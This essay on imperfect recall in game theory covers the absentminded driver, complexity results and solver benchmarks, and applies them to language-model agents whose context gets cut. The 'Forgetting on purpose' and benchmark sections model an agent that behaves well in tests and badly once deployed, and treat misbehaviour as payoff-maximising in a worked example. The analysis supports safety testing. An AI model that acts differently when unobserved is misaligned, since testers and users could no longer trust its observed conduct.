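# Imperfect recall and rational repetition in agents that forget their own history

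## What a forgetful agent is and how to describe its situation

An agent has imperfect recall when it loses information it once had, including information about what it has already done. Game theorists have known about imperfect recall since the 1950s, but they mostly kept it out of their models. It became a lively subject only in the 1990s, when they disagreed about a puzzle involving an absentminded driver. Imperfect recall now also affects software agents built on language models, which work from a text of limited length that the programs running them repeatedly cut. Such an agent may repeat a failed action or undo work it did an hour earlier, even though its goals have not changed.

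Suppose a coding agent has to fix a failing test. Early on it raises a timeout from 5 seconds to 30, runs the test, sees it fail again and restores the old value. It then spends forty steps reading other files. By then the surrounding program has deleted the oldest messages to save space, including the record of the first attempt. The agent looks at the failing test again and raises the timeout from 5 seconds to 30.

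Did it act irrationally? Anyone reading the full log would be tempted to say so. But the agent did not have the full log. If the timeout was the sensible thing to try first, given the test and the configuration file, and the agent again has the test and the configuration file and nothing else, it is hard to point to the mistake in its second choice. (One might fault it for something earlier, such as leaving no note.)

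Most of the theory of sequential games relies on perfect recall, the absence of any such forgetting, and Battigalli (1997) notes that theorists regard it as an assumption about rationality. On that view, a forgetful agent falls short of rationality before it has chosen anything. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, instead study what a person who takes several actions in a row should do given their memory constraints. This is a more useful starting point for software, because the designer usually decides what stays in the text and the agent should not be faulted for that decision.

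### Trees, information sets and recall

Game theorists describe such a situation with a decision tree, a diagram of everything that could happen. Some of its branching points are decision points, where the agent chooses an action. The others are chance events with fixed probabilities, such as whether a test server crashes. Every path from the root to an end is one possible run of the task, and every end has a payoff.

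An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. The agent knows which set it is in and can form beliefs about which point it has reached, but it cannot plan to act differently at two points in the same set. Suppose a test fails either because the fix is wrong or because the network went down, and the agent sees only the failure. The decision points that follow these two causes are in the same information set. The agent has not forgotten anything in this example, since it never knew why the test failed.

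Harold Kuhn introduced perfect recall in 1953. In his words, a player with perfect recall may remember "everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices at those moves" (quoted in Battigalli and Generoso, *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, 2021). Piccione and Rubinstein write exp(*h*) for the agent's experience at a decision point *h*, which is the ordered list of information sets it has passed through and actions it has taken, ending with its current information set. The agent has perfect recall if exp(*h*) = exp(*h*′) whenever *h* and *h*′ lie in the same information set. The current set is then enough to reconstruct the agent's whole history. If even one set contains two points with different experiences, the agent has imperfect recall. The coding agent has imperfect recall because "timeout already tried" and "timeout never tried" are in the same information set.

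Perfect recall combines several abilities that can fail separately. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) uses a 1999 result by Klaus Ritzberger to split it into three conditions: the player never forgets what he did, he never forgets what he knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for him. For example, an agent can forget the result of a test and still know that it ran one. It can also lose track of where it is in time, which is stranger and causes most of the difficulties in the theory.

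An agent is absentminded when two points on the *same path* lie in one information set, so it cannot tell whether it has already faced the present decision. The standard example, from Piccione and Rubinstein, is a driver who must leave the highway at the second exit, but the intersections look alike and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) uses two coin games to distinguish absentmindedness from ordinary forgetting. Both are versions of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In the first version, Bob must submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, and he forfeits if his two moves disagree. He is forgetful because on the day he knows that he has submitted a move but not which one. He can still use a different rule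 for each of the two decisions. In the second version, the coins start heads up and Bob decides whether to turn his over. He is absentminded because when he sees heads, he cannot tell whether he has already decided to leave the coin alone, so he may decide twice, using the same rule both times.

A rule may also involve chance. With fresh randomness, which the literature calls a "behavioural strategy", the agent makes a new random draw at each decision, independent of earlier draws. For example, the coding agent might toss a coin at every step to choose which module to patch. An agent can instead draw once, before the start, and then follow a fixed plan. Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall can produce the same odds over outcomes either way. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restates this theorem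 and its limits. With imperfect recall, the equivalence breaks down. If forgetful Bob tosses a new coin on each occasion, half the time his two moves clash and he forfeits. If he tosses once before the start, his moves can agree and his opponent still can't predict them. He then has to carry the result of that toss with him, and a software agent would have to store it.

The last part of the description is the agent's preferences. Piccione and Rubinstein assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Each final outcome has a number, its utility, and the agent ranks plans by their average utility, weighted by probability. If an edit repairs the test with probability 0.3, and a repaired test is worth 1 and an unrepaired one 0, the edit has an expected utility of 0.3. Preferences that one utility function can represent are coherent and contain no cycles, so an agent that prefers a repaired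 test to a failing one, and a failing test to a deleted one, also prefers repaired to deleted. An agent with a cycle is open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it poorer each time round. In this model the preferences concern final outcomes and stay fixed throughout, so any repeats and reversals it produces come from an agent with coherent preferences.

### What a language-model agent has in front of it

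*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on summarising agents' histories, describes the loop in which most such agents run. The model reasons over the conversation so far and calls a tool, such as a test runner. The program around it appends the call and its output to the conversation, and the model reads the result and continues. The text the model reads at each step is its context. Its weights don't change between steps, so whatever the agent "remembers" at step 40 is either in the context or somewhere in its environment where it can look it up.

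These agents routinely forget parts of their history because contexts grow quickly and every model has a maximum length. Developers also cut the context before it reaches that limit, because accuracy declines as the text gets longer even when everything relevant is still in it. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic recommends replacing the history with a summary at about 5,000 to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) for some workloads, and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones.

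What disappears depends on the method. Truncation removes the oldest steps entirely. Masking deletes old tool outputs and keeps the calls, so the agent can see that it ran the tests but not the results. Some systems delete old reasoning, so the agent can see that it changed a line but not why, which makes it harder to decide whether to undo the change. Compaction replaces earlier steps with a summary that a language model writes. A restarted session begins with only the task description and whatever the last session left on disk.

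| Method | Earlier actions | Earlier observations | Reasons | Count of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | gone for the oldest steps | gone for the oldest steps | gone for the oldest steps | gone, unless the program numbers the steps |
| Masking old tool outputs | present | gone | present | present |
| Deleting old reasoning | present | present | gone | present |
| Compaction | as the summary has it | as the summary has it | as the summary has it | often gone |
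| Restarted session | gone, except for traces in files | gone, except for traces in files | gone, unless someone wrote them down | gone |

Compaction is the least predictable of these, because the summariser has to predict what the agent will need later. Chen and colleagues give examples of wrong predictions from real runs. In a web-search task, the agent had three candidate names, one of which, Tom, was partly verified. The summary listed the other two as awaiting verification but left out Tom, who was the right answer, and the agent never came back to him. In a coding task, the agent had removed calls to a function from one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code by following it.

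Only the search task is a case of forgetting in the theory's sense. In the coding task the agent acquired a false belief about its instructions. A decision tree can still represent this if it treats the summariser as a chance move that sometimes writes the wrong thing. The point where the user really wanted the function gone everywhere then shares an information set with the point where the summariser garbled the request, and a careful agent would allow for both. In the workloads of Chen and colleagues, omissions made up roughly 90 per cent of the failures, so plain forgetting accounts for most of them.

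### Forgetting on purpose

Designers may make an agent forget to protect people's privacy, as well as to save space. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving assistant that takes over when the human makes a major error. It must then reason about how good the driver generally is, but it is not allowed to store information about him. Privacy rules also require forgetting in a medical system that screens blood donors, an example from *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). People will be slow to disclose their medical history unless the system deletes what it learned about those it turned down.

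Safety testing gives another reason. A tester learns little from a simulated trial if the agent can recognise the simulation, since it could behave well there and differently once deployed. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues point out that the tester therefore needs an agent that also forgets whether it has acted in a simulation before, which makes the agent absentminded by design.

Schlegel and Sun study agents that can commit to forgetting. An old problem in selling information is that the buyer wants to inspect it before paying, and after inspecting it he has no need to pay. The two can trade if the buyer's agent can bind itself to forget what it read unless the sale goes through. A promise alone is not enough, because software can keep hidden copies, so Schlegel and Sun propose running the agent inside secure hardware that lets outsiders verify which program it is executing. In their model,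 the agent still knows afterwards that it has chosen to forget.

These agents forget because someone had good reason to make them forget. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that imperfect recall is in itself irrational.

### From a context rule to a tree

To judge a particular agent one needs its tree, and the developer's rule for building the context supplies most of it.

The first step in describing a forgetful agent's situation is to list its decision points. Each call to the model is a decision point, and the history that led to it, including chance events, fixes its place in the tree. The next step is to write down the context that the rule would produce at each point and group the points whose contexts contain the same usable information and allow the same actions. The agent has imperfect recall if any group contains two points that differ in the agent's own experience. It is absentminded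 if any group contains a point that lies on the path to another point in that group.

A small coding task shows how this goes. A test fails because of a fault either in the parser or in the cache, with equal probability. The agent gets at most two calls, and on each it patches one of the two modules. A correct patch makes the test pass and ends the task. A wrong patch fails, and the program rolls it back, so that the files look as they did at the start. There are four decision points:

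- P1: first call, fault in the parser
- C1: first call, fault in the cache
- P2: second call, fault in the parser, after a patch to the cache has failed
- C2: second call, fault in the cache, after a patch to the parser has failed

The groups depend on what the context contains at the second call.

| Context at the second call | Information sets | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | {P1, C1}, {P2}, {C2} | perfect recall |
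| Test output masked | {P1, C1}, {P2}, {C2} | perfect recall |
| First step dropped, calls numbered | {P1, C1}, {P2, C2} | forgetful, not absentminded |
| First step dropped, calls not numbered | {P1, C1, P2, C2} | absentminded |

Masking does no harm here. The agent no longer sees that its first patch failed, but it can infer this because a second call happens only after a failure. If the agent also had to decide whether to submit its work after a pass, the same masking would do some harm. The effect of masking depends on what information the agent can recover from the context, which can be more than the text states.

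The bottom row is a simplified version of the timeout story. All four points share one context, so any fixed rule has to prescribe the same patch at all four. An agent whose rule is "patch the parser" will therefore patch the parser again if the first attempt fails. An agent that instead chooses by a fresh coin toss on every call would repeat itself in half the runs that reach a second call. Both agents follow their rules correctly. Deciding whether either should have had a different rule requires comparing the rules available.

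Numbering the calls eliminates absentmindedness. Carminati and colleagues call a game timeable if all the points in any one information set lie at the same depth in the tree, so every player knows how many actions have been taken. Two points on one path never have the same depth, so a timeable game cannot contain absentmindedness. In the coding task, an agent whose calls are numbered can follow the plan "parser on the first call, cache on the second" and never repeat itself, although at the second call it has no memory of the first.

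However, the counter does not restore what the agent saw. Suppose the first call runs a diagnostic that identifies the faulty module and the second call applies a patch. If the first step is dropped from the context but the calls are numbered, the agent knows that it ran the diagnostic but not which module it identified. The agent could decide its actions in advance, but it could not know the result before running the diagnostic. The counter also has to come from outside the part of the context that gets cut, and it must not reset with each new session.

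Deciding what counts as "usable" in the grouping step requires judgement. Piccione and Rubinstein remark that a driver may fail to realise that he is at the 17th exit because he has forgotten the 16th, or because he cannot draw the inference even with a perfect picture of every intersection. Similarly, a language model's context may contain a stray timestamp from which a clever reader could deduce that an hour has passed, and we must decide whether that separates two decision points. Grouping only identical texts makes the agent answerable for every clue it missed, while a generous grouping can excuse almost any blunder. A reasonable middle course is to ask the model directly, with the context in front of it, whether it has already tried raising the timeout. If it answers correctly but then raises the timeout anyway, it had the information and its mistake is not a failure of memory.

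### Files and logs as records

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the agent has no external memory aids, so their driver cannot tie a knot in his handkerchief to remind himself. This restriction does not apply to coding agents. Any trace of earlier steps that a coding agent can still read, in its context or its environment, is a record.

The standard tree makes records easy to overlook because an information set combines what the agent received with what it retained. Battigalli and Generoso want to separate the two, and they use chess to show why. In a friendly game across a table, the players see each move and the resulting position, but nobody reminds them of earlier moves. On an online platform, the full list of moves stays on the screen. In blind chess, they learn only the latest move. A player with a perfect memory has the same information in all three settings, while a forgetful player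 does much better online.

Version-control histories, edited files and test logs record a coding agent's history, as the list of moves does for the chess player. In the timeout story, the configuration file could have been such a record. If the agent had left the value at 30, the file at step 40 would have differed from the file at step 1, and the two moments would have been in different information sets. But the agent restored the original value after the attempt failed, which removed the only trace of the attempt.

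Reading a log is an action, so a log that the agent could open but has not opened adds a branch to the tree, and the information sets divide only further along that branch. The same is true of systems that move old steps to an external store and fetch them on demand. The history remains in the store, but any step that the search does not return is missing from the context. An agent with such a store can look up its history, which a purely forgetful agent cannot do, so when it repeats a failed fix, the mistake may be that it did not look.

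### Should one information set hold two points on a path?

The grouping procedure allows a single path to pass through the same information set twice. Hillas and Kvasov recount in *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall* that Kuhn's definition of a game required every play to cross each information set at most once, and that John Isbell dropped this requirement in 1957. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, wants to restore it. He thinks every decision problem can and should be formulated so that no information set contains more than one decision point on a path. In his view, bad modelling produces the driver's paradox, in which the driver wishes to change his plan at the intersection without having learned anything new.

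His reformulation replaces the one driver with two agents who share his interests. Each agent is equally likely to act first, has his own information set, and takes the other's behaviour as given. Each acts at most once, so no path through the game passes through the same information set twice. The game has exactly one equilibrium in which both agents behave alike, and it coincides with the best plan for the original driver.

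In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein raise two serious objections to describing the driver as separate agents. First, this description rules out from the start that the driver controls what he does at a later intersection, which is the point in dispute. Second, the two-agent game has an additional equilibrium, in which one agent exits and the other drives on, with a payoff that the real driver cannot reach.

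The complaint about the extra equilibrium applies to the coding task. If we treat the two unnumbered calls as two agents, there is an equilibrium in which one always patches the parser and the other always patches the cache, so together they never fail. But two calls to the same model with the same context cannot divide the work this way, because the context doesn't specify which agent each call is. If a developer named each call, the names would appear in the contexts, so the decision points would no longer share an information set and there would be no absentmindedness to model.

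Gilboa's picture still has some merit, because two calls to a model are separate events and neither can directly control the other. But one developer chooses the same model and context rule for both, which is why Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues find it useful to treat many running copies of a program as a single agent whose copies lack one another's information. For planning, the most important fact about an agent that cannot tell its calls apart is that it adopts the same rule for both, and a single information set with two points on one path represents this.

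## Finding the best plan before starting

An advance plan is a rule for acting in every information set of the tree, and its value is its expected payoff before the start, or "ex ante". The plan with the highest value is the best that an agent with this memory could do. It is a fair standard for a forgetful agent because every advance plan already allows for what the agent will forget.

### The absentminded driver

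In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver sits in a bar planning his trip home. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he ends up at a motel, with a payoff of 1. Both intersections lie in one information set, so he can't tell which one he has reached, and he knows this while he is still in the bar.

If he can't randomise, he has two plans. If he plans to exit, he leaves at the first intersection and earns 0. If he plans to continue, he ends up at the motel and earns 1. Neither plan gets him home, because he would have to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, and a fixed rule prescribes the same action at both.

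Now let him continue with probability *p*, with a new draw at each intersection. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is

U(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3. In nine trips using this plan, he ends up, on average, in the disastrous area three times, at home twice and at the motel four times. No other plan open to him does better, though tossing a fair coin at each intersection comes close, at 1.25.

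How much he gains depends on the payoffs. If home is worth *H* instead of 4, the slope of his expected payoff at *p* = 1 is 2 − *H*, so he should randomise only if home is worth more than twice as much as the motel. At *H* = 1.5, for example, he should always drive on.

### One coin or many

If the driver tosses a coin once, in the bar, to decide whether to always continue or always exit, his expected payoff is an average of 1 and 0, which cannot exceed 1. Likewise, no lottery over fixed plans can do better than the best of those plans, since an average is never higher than the largest number in it. Bob gained from a single toss in the coin game of the previous section because his opponent was trying to predict him, but the driver has no opponent.

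Fresh randomness helps because it can make the driver act differently at two points that he can't tell apart. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which a player earns 1 only by choosing a particular action on the first visit and the other on the second. Every fixed rule earns nothing, while flipping a fair coin at each visit earns 1/4 on average. In the coding task with two unnumbered calls, an agent that patches the parser with probability *p* succeeds with probability 1/2 + *p* − *p*², which is 1/2 for either fixed rule and 3/4 for a fair coin.

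Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues give the practical example of a content recommender installed on many phones that cannot communicate during the day. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, all users see the same content and the developer learns very little. The developer learns more when each copy chooses at random, because this creates an experiment that compares how users respond to different content.

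An agent that is forgetful but not absentminded never needs to randomise. Each path passes through any information set at most once, so if the rest of the plan stays fixed, the expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from the actions available at that set. Replacing the random choice with the best of these actions cannot lower the payoff, and doing this for one information set after another produces a fixed plan. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this result to Isbell and add the converse that, for any tree with absentmindedness, some assignment of payoffs makes a random plan strictly better than every fixed one. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) assumes throughout that there is no absentmindedness, so some fixed plan always attains the best payoff in its setting. Numbering the calls prevents absentmindedness, so an agent with numbered calls does not need to randomise.

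An agent may or may not be able to randomise. In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein object to assuming that random devices are available, and they think the driver's problem is most puzzling without them. A language model usually draws each next word at random, so two calls with the same context can lead to different actions. But the probabilities come from its training and may not be close to the best ones. If the developer makes it always choose the most likely word, most of the randomness disappears, and any plan that relied on it no longer works.

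### Forgetful problems as polynomials

The driver's expected payoff is a polynomial in *p*, and this is true of forgetful agents in general. The probability of reaching an ending *z* is the product of the probabilities of the choices and chance events on the way there. If *x* stands for all of the agent's choice probabilities and *u*(*z*) for the payoff at *z*, then

U(*x*) = Σ *u*(*z*) · P(*z* | *x*), summed over all endings *z*.

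Each product contains at most one choice from any information set unless the agent is absentminded, in which case it can contain several, as in the driver's *p*².

The translation also works in the other direction. Gimbert and colleagues prove that every polynomial is the expected payoff of some one-player game with imperfect recall, where each variable is the probability of choosing "left" in one information set. Their example is 3*x*² + 5*xy* − 8*y*² − 1. Chance first picks one of the four terms, each with probability 1/4. For 3*x*², the player goes through the *x* information set twice and earns 12 for choosing left both times. For 5*xy*, the player goes through the *x* set and then the *y* set, and earns 20 for choosing left in both. For −8*y*², the player goes through the *y* set twice and loses 32 for choosing left both times. Any other choices in these three cases earn 0. The last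 term ends the game at once with a loss of 4. Each payoff is four times the term's coefficient, which cancels the 1/4 probability. The best plan is to always choose left in the *x* set and to choose left with probability 5/16 in the *y* set, for an expected payoff of about 2.78.

So a general method for finding a forgetful agent's best plan would be a general method for maximising polynomials over choice probabilities. The dependence also lets game theorists borrow tools. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) takes up a technique for proving that no plan can beat a given value. For the driver, the proof fits on one line:

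4/3 − U(*p*) = 3(*p* − 2/3)².

A square is never negative, so no *p* earns more than 4/3. With many variables, finding such an expression is much harder.

### How hard the best plan is to find

With perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the tree. With imperfect recall, no algorithm can do this if the standard conjectures of computer science hold. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues show that deciding whether any plan reaches a given target payoff is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also yield fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one.

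One of their proofs turns a logic puzzle into a decision problem for a forgetful agent. The puzzle is a formula made of clauses with three variables each, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Chance picks a clause, and the agent has to give a truth value for each of its variables, one at a time. The agent knows which variable it is being asked about, but not which clause was picked or what it answered before. It earns 1 if its answers satisfy the clause. A fixed plan is therefore one assignment of truth values for the whole formula, and some plan earns exactly 1 only if an assignment satisfies every clause. Finding such an assignment is a standard NP-hard problem. If the agent remembered its earlier questions and answers, it could choose its answer about *z* to fit what it had said about *x* and *y*, and an algorithm could find its best plan quickly.

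This proof works without absentmindedness, with only two actions per information set and a tree of depth 4. With three actions per set, depth 3 is enough. If the agent is absentminded, a single information set and depth 3 are enough, as long as the number of actions can grow. With one set and two actions, as in the driver's case, the problem is easy because it only involves maximizing a polynomial in one variable. In the absentminded case, no algorithm can approximate the best payoff to within an arbitrary fraction ε of the payoff range in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the tree, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues also restate the result that, for any fixed gap below 1/8, it is NP-complete to tell whether some plan reaches the target or every plan misses it by at least that gap.

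Without absentmindedness, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is quick to check. The agent can write down a fixed plan and compute its payoff. With absentmindedness, the best probabilities may be irrational numbers, and Gimbert and colleagues show that the exact problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class of problems that can be restated this way is called ∃ℝ, and it lies somewhere between NP and the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

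| The agent's memory | Can randomising help? | Is a target payoff within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | no | polynomial time |
| A-loss recall | no | polynomial time |
| Forgetful, not absentminded | no | NP-complete |
| Absentminded | sometimes | ∃ℝ-complete |

These are all worst-case results, and they measure difficulty relative to the size of the tree when written out in full. They don't imply that a particular agent's problem is hard, or that decent plans are rare. In the logic puzzle, an agent that answers every question by tossing a coin satisfies a clause with three different variables seven times out of eight.

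The table's second row covers A-loss recall, a milder kind of forgetting. An agent has A-loss recall if it is not absentminded and all its forgetting can be traced to forgetting its own actions, so it remembers where it acted but not what it did there. Formally, if the agent's histories at two decision points in the same information set differ, the first difference must be two different actions at one earlier information set. The coding agent with numbered calls qualifies because at the second call it has forgotten only which module it patched. The agent that ran a diagnostic and lost the result does not qualify because it has forgotten an observation. Masking old tool outputs tends to cause this harder kind of loss.

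Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) extend the easy class by changing the order of moves. In their example, Alice and Bob share a goal and are treated as a single forgetful player. After a die is rolled, Alice picks a side of her coin and then Bob picks a side of his. They have to match if the number is even and differ if it is odd. In one version, Alice learns something about the roll and Bob learns nothing, so when Bob moves, the player has forgotten an observation and the game is not A-loss. But the payoff depends on a product of their choice probabilities, which is the same in either order. If Bob moves first, the player has forgotten only Bob's action by Alice's turn, which makes the game A-loss. An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether such a reordering exists. Any game without absentmindedness has an equivalent with A-loss recall, but the equivalent's tree may be exponentially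 larger, so the conversion doesn't necessarily make the game easier to solve.

### Plans that are only stable

When the best plan is too hard to find, researchers look for a stable plan, which the literature calls a "CDT equilibrium" after causal decision theory. A plan is stable if no change of action at a single decision point would improve it while all other choices stay fixed, including those at other visits to the same information set. Where the agent cannot tell which point it has reached, this test weights each point by the plan's probability of reaching it. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the stable plans are exactly those that satisfy the KKT conditions, the usual first-order test for a maximum. Under these conditions, no small shift of probability from one action to another raises the payoff at first order. Every best plan is stable, so a stable plan always exists.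 For the driver, the only stable plan is *p* = 2/3.

A stable plan can be a bad one. Suppose an agent visits the same information set twice and chooses L or R each time. It earns 1 if it chooses L both times, 2 if it chooses R both times, and 0 if its choices differ. For example, an agent might write two modules in separate sessions without knowing which session it is in. L is the old date format, R is a better one, and the program breaks if the modules use different formats.

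"Always L" is stable. If the agent switches to R on one visit, the other visit still produces L and the payoff drops from 1 to 0. Yet "always R" earns twice as much. If *q* is the probability of choosing R on each visit, then

U(*q*) = (1 − *q*)² + 2*q*² = 1 − 2*q* + 3*q*².

Starting from "always L", adding a little R lowers the payoff. It falls to 2/3 at *q* = 1/3 and doesn't get back to 1 until *q* = 2/3. A learner that starts below 1/3 and adjusts its rule in small steps therefore drifts back to "always L". It gets stuck in the worse routine, although each choice it makes is right given the other. The rule at *q* = 1/3 is the worst of all, yet no single change improves it, because L and R both earn 2/3 against the other visit.

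A stable plan can lose more than half of the best plan's payoff. In an example from Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent can choose L, C or R at an information set that it may visit twice. To get the top payoff of 5, it must choose L on the first visit, R on the second and then X. Always choosing C, and choosing X if the occasion arose, earns 0. This plan is stable because no single departure from it leads to the 5. The best plan tosses a fair coin between L and R on each visit, then chooses X if the occasion arises, and earns 5/4.

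Finding a stable plan is easier than finding the best one, but it is still not easy at very high precision. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues show that, even without absentmindedness, this search is hard for CLS, a class of problems that ask for the end point of a process of gradual improvement. At moderate precision, ordinary gradient methods find a stable plan in reasonable time.

### What algorithms find in practice

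Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for such problems, with 61 instances from three families. In the simulation problems, a tester may run an agent in simulation several times before deploying it, and the agent can't tell a test from deployment. In the subgroup problems, the agent looks for suitable candidates in a network and, like the system that screens blood donors, must forget the unsuitable ones. This resembles playing Battleship while remembering hits and forgetting misses. The third family consists of random trees with random payoffs.

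The simulation family contains the same kind of trap as the two-visit problem. In a simple example, the tester simulates with probability 4/5 at each opportunity, at most twice, and an agent that misbehaves in a simulation gets nothing. A deployed agent earns 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. If the agent behaves well with probability *g*, its expected payoff is (0.2 + 0.16*g* + 0.64*g*²)(10 − 9*g*). The best plan behaves well about 55 per cent of the time and earns about 2.43. Always behaving badly earns 2 and is stable, because a slight increase in good behaviour loses more after deployment than it gains in the tests.

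The team used Gurobi, a commercial solver that is guaranteed to find the best plan if it finishes. It finished on 28 per cent of the instances. It failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 tree nodes and on other problems with more than about 20,000. It took an hour and 42 minutes on a simulation problem with 34,000 nodes, while the faster methods reached the same payoff in seconds.

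Those faster methods search only for stable plans. Gradient descent (here ascent) moves the choice probabilities a small step in the direction that raises the payoff, and someone has to choose the step size. The AMSGrad variant adapts its steps to past gradients. Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000 and poker programs later adopted, keeps a score for each action that records how much better that action would have done than the current mixture. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive scores and has no step size to tune. A version called RM⁺ resets negative scores to zero.

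| Method | Converged | Found the best payoff of any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM⁺ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Regret matching clearly beats plain gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude in speed. The comparison with AMSGrad is closer. AMSGrad converged on all but one instance, though its reported results come from the best of 27 settings. It also tended to converge to worse plans. On a subgroup problem with 2.2 million nodes, it took 23 minutes to converge to a plan worth 15.87, while regret matching took 2 hours and 22 minutes to reach one worth 16.36.

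In the main comparison by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, every faster method reached the best payoff on the instances where Gurobi had established it. This suggests that bad stable plans are rarer in practice than the theory allows, but these were mostly small problems. On a random problem with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a plan worth 0.69 when it reached its time limit, while AMSGrad and regret matching found plans worth 0.65 and gradient descent found one worth 0.55. The researchers also construct problems in which the faster methods almost always fail. One has the payoff (*x*^*k* − ε)²/ε. With ε = 0.1 and *k* = 20, a search that starts below *x* = 0.89 ends at a plan worth 0.1, when the best is worth 8.1. In another, regret matching overshoots on its first step and stays at the worst plan available, while gradient descent finds the best one if it starts close enough.

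All 61 problems are trees written out node by node, the largest with about 23 million nodes. The tree for a coding agent with ten options at each step would exceed that size after eight steps. So developers of real agents can seldom compute the best plan and have to compare a few candidate rules by running them. The candidates need to include some that change the behaviour at every visit at once, because changing one visit at a time would never lead from "always L" to "always R".

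## Deciding again on the way

While still in the bar, Piccione and Rubinstein's driver chooses the best advance plan, which is to continue with probability 2/3 at every intersection. If he works out again what to do when he reaches an intersection, one natural way of calculating leads him to prefer a different plan, even though he knew he would get there, has learned nothing about the road, and still wants to get home.

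The conflict is easiest to see if the driver can't randomise. His best plan is then to always continue, which earns 1. Under this plan he passes both intersections, so when he comes to one he gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting now has an expected payoff of 2, so he would rather exit. But if he always exits, he never reaches the second intersection, so he must be at the first, where exiting earns nothing. He therefore has reason to abandon either plan when he decides again at an intersection. He wants to keep to a plan when neither his information nor his tastes have changed, but he can't do that and also maximise his expected payoff given what he believes, as he wants to.

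### A new plan at every intersection

If he can randomise, he first needs a belief about where he is. Suppose he makes 300 trips on his plan. He reaches the first intersection on all 300 and continues past it on 200, so he reaches the second 200 times. Of his 500 arrivals at an intersection, 300 are at the first, so he should believe with probability 3/5 that he is there now. In general, a driver who continues with probability *p* assigns the first intersection a probability of 1/(1 + *p*).

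Now let him choose a new probability *q* of continuing, to use at this intersection and at any later one. If he is at the first intersection, *q* is worth 4*q* − 3*q*², just as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. Weighting the two by his belief gives

V(*q*) = 3/5 · (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3*q*) = 1.6 + 1.2*q* − 1.8*q*².

Keeping to *q* = 2/3 is worth 1.6, but the best choice is now *q* = 1/3, which is worth 1.8. He therefore wants to continue half as often as he had planned.

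If he gives in, he will do so at both intersections, since they look alike to him, and his average payoff per trip will be 1 instead of 4/3. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 should believe with probability 3/4 that he is at the first intersection, and given that belief, his best new plan is to continue with probability 1/2. From 1/2 he moves to 5/12, and then to 11/24. If *p* is his current probability of continuing, the best revision is (4 − 3*p*)/6, and repeated revisions converge on *p* = 4/9, the only plan this formula leaves unchanged. A driver with this plan exits with probability 5/9 and earns 32/27 on average, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 he would have earned with his original plan.

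### Controlling one choice at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. In the sum above, the driver assumes that his choice now also settles what he will do at the next intersection. In their view, he can determine only what he does at his current intersection, and he knows that he would reason the same way at the other one. He can coordinate the two choices only in the bar.

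The driver can therefore hold his probability of continuing at the other intersection fixed at 2/3 and decide only what to do at the current one. He still believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first intersection.

- If he exits, he gets 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, for an expected payoff of 2/5 · 4 = 1.6.
- If he continues from the first intersection, he faces the second with his plan of 2/3, which is worth 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 4 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. The expected payoff is 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 1.6.

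He is indifferent between continuing and exiting, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. This follows from how he chose it. For a driver with plan *p*, continuing beats exiting by (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*). The numerator is the slope of U(*p*), the expected payoff he maximised in the bar. That slope is zero at the best plan, so the difference between continuing and exiting is also zero.

Indifference is only weak support, though. Exiting for certain is also worth 1.6 to him, as long as he assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. If he acted on this every time, he would always exit and earn 0. For a driver without a coin, no fixed plan passes the test. If his other choice is "continue", exiting now is worth 2 and continuing is worth only 1. If his other choice is "exit", continuing now gets him home, which is worth 4.

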